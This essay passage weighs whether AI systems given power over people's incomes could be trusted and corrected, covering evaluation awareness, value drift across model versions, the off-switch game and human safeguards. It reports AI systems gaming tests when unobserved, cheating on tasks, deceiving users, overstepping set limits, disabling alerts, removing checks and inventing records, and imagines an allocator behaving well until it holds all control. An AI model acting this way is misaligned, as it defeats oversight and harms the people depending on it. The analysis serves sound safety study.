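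### Whether they would hold once the AI has power

People can't find out what an AI allocator will do with power over everyone's income without giving it that power. Until then, they can only test it in made-up situations that resemble having that power, and they learn little if the AI recognises the situations as tests.

Suppose one in five candidate allocators would abuse real power, and that these allocators behave badly in any test they don't recognise as a test. If they recognise half of all tests, a candidate that passes one has an 89% chance of being sound, up from 80% before the test. If they recognise nine in ten, the chance rises only to 82%. Passing ten such tests would raise it to 92%, but only if recognising each test were independent of recognising the others. An allocator that had learned what tests generally look like could pass all ten as easily as one.

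Current models often recognise tests. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports another result from Anthropic's system card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts, and a judge scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behaviour. The judge linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

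In one small experiment, telling a model that its behaviour was being tested made that behaviour look much better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned the test. The previous version cheated in 57% and 53% of runs, respectively. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

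OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. So tests that models recognise can still show which of two models is safer, but they may be a poor guide to how safe either one is. Running an economy would also resemble today's real use far less than the tests do.

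Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might get around this problem because it doesn't require fooling the AI. Researchers can identify tens of millions of patterns of activity in Claude, called "features", that correspond to ideas people can understand, and can change the model's behaviour by activating them. Amodei describes an experiment in which a test model became more misaligned after Anthropic's researchers directly altered its beliefs so that it thought nobody was evaluating it.

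Amodei argues that by looking inside a model, people could in principle deduce what it would do in a situation they can't test. People would need this kind of evidence about an allocator. But predicting how a model would treat a billion people who depended on it is much harder than detecting that it thinks it is in a test. Amodei recommends interpretability as one of several independent checks.

### Whether later versions would share them

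Developers often replace their models. Mythos 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, and the large improvement in the sandbox test suggests that behaviour can change a lot in that time, though it can also change for the worse.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing. But it was worse at staying within the limits users had set, and sometimes continued without asking permission. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it was also more deceptive, and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described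 a trade-off between improving the model's capabilities and improving its safety.

OpenAI caught the problem before the release and gave up a product because of it, which is encouraging because it shows that the tests catch some problems. But humans compared the versions and decided not to release the new one. If AI systems trained the next allocators, they would make that comparison themselves, by whatever standards they then had.

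Small risks also add up over many replacements. If developers replaced the allocators five times a year, there would be 100 replacements in 20 years. If each had a 1% chance of losing the original values without anyone noticing, those values would have a 37% chance of surviving all 100. If the risk were 0.1% each time, their chance of surviving would be 90%.

Checking each version thoroughly would help, but developers are under pressure to check only what has changed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi observes that Anthropic presents its safety case for the new model as a list of differences from the previous case. He likes the format but fears that it will let old arguments stand after they have stopped being convincing, because each small change seems harmless alone. OpenAI likewise warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for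 the next.

### Whether people could correct mistakes

People could accept more uncertainty about the allocators if they could reliably correct them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a way to give AI systems a reason to accept correction. Their only objective would be to satisfy human preferences, but they would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. In a later article, quoted by Mohseni, Russell argues that such a machine "will defer to human control actions".

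Russell and three colleagues worked out the reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). Let $U$ be how good an action would be for people. The AI doesn't know $U$, but a person who does will allow the action if $U$ is positive and stop it if $U$ is negative. The AI then expects

$$E[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(E[U],\,0)$$

Letting the person decide is worth at least as much as the most the AI can expect from deciding alone, because the person stops the actions that would do harm and allows the rest.

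Suppose an allocator proposes moving Oskar to a new treatment. The move is worth 10 if he would want it and −20 if he wouldn't. Leaving things as they are is worth 0.

| Chance that Oskar would want it | Decide alone | Ask someone who is always right | Ask someone who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

An allocator that is 70% sure has a strong reason to ask a person. At 99%, asking adds almost nothing even if the person is always right, and is worse than deciding alone if the person sometimes makes mistakes. With these numbers, an allocator stops deferring to a slightly unreliable person once it is more than about 97% sure.

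This is a problem when the allocator is sure but wrong, since Oskar would get the treatment he wants if it were right. The danger is particular to allocators because people who had adapted to the reward rule would seem to confirm it. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that if programmers misspecify what people might want, an AI of this kind can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has raised a related objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that has learned everything it thinks people can teach it gains nothing by asking again, even if it is still uncertain.

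Russell's supporters can reply that people's preferences keep changing, so an allocator that understood this would always have more to learn. This reply helps as long as people's answers still give the allocator information it can't work out itself, but the more accurately it could predict Oskar's answers, the less reason it would have to ask him.

Developers could instead train an AI to accept correction regardless of how sure it is. Microsoft's code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, requires a model to let users turn it off. A rule like this doesn't weaken as the AI learns more, but people would again have to know that training had instilled it, and that the AI would apply it correctly. OpenAI, for example, describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send messages also applied to them.

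People also have to find out about a mistake before they can correct it. OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors to search for situations where a model misbehaves. These auditors have found models removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. If an allocator invented records of payments it hadn't made, officials who looked only at the records wouldn't know, although the people who went unpaid would.

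### What safeguards leave in human hands

People could keep some control over the allocators in several ways, which differ in what people retain and how long it would last.

| Safeguard | What people keep | Once people have no leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over authority in stages | The decision whether to hand over more | Nothing is left to decide after the last stage |
| Outside evaluators | Information about the allocators | They can report a problem, but nobody can act on it |
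| Human veto | The power to refuse a decision | It works only if the systems that make the payments respect it |
| Several independent allocators | A choice between allocators | It works only if the allocators want people to choose them |
| A guaranteed minimum | An income that no allocator sets | It lasts while AI systems respect people's claim to whatever pays for it |

Handing over authority in stages keeps early mistakes small. If allocators at first controlled only a tenth of all transfers, a badly designed reward rule would do a tenth of the damage. But an allocator that planned to keep everything would do better to behave well until it controlled everything, so stages tend to expose incompetent or impatient allocators but not patient ones. People would also have to keep the officials, records and payment systems needed to take the work back.

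Outside evaluators already exist. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, all tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. But developers still do much of the testing themselves, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. thezvi notes that METR tested an early version of the model that differed from the released one, and suspects METR didn't get to run many tests. Evaluators depend on developers for access, so if AI systems ran the developers, evaluators would need permission from the systems they were evaluating.

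A human veto over individual payments would be hard to use. In a country of 50 million people, 1,000 officials who each reviewed 50 payments a day could check about 2% of the monthly payments. They could review general rules much more thoroughly. The value of a veto also depends on what happens after people use it. Suppose the allocators propose to cut Mira's payment from $3,000 to $2,500. If a veto stops all payments until the two sides agree, people will accept the cut, because $2,500 is better than nothing. If last year's payments continue in the meantime, people can refuse without losing income.

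Several allocators could catch each other's errors. Suppose Oskar's operation goes ahead if at least two of three allocators approve it, and each wrongly refuses 5% of patients. If their errors are independent, the group wrongly refuses only 0.7%. If they all make the same errors, the group wrongly refuses 5%, no fewer than a single allocator would. Amodei expects AI systems to share errors more than people do, because developers use similar training methods and most systems may come from a very small number of base models.

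Letting people switch allocators could restore some of Hardin's kind of trust. If each allocator's budget depended on how many people chose it, it would have the same reason as the grocer to treat them well. Somebody would still have to set and enforce those budgets, and an allocator that could get resources without people's approval would lose that reason.

A guaranteed minimum reduces how much people have to entrust to the allocators. A fund outside the allocators' control could pay Mira the $2,500 a month she needs. She would still have to spend it on food that AI systems produced, so a safer minimum would include some of the necessities themselves, such as homes, farmland and power stations that people still knew how to run.

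Powerful enough AI systems could take these too, but they would have to do so openly, whereas an allocator with full discretion could ruin Mira just by changing its assessment of her.
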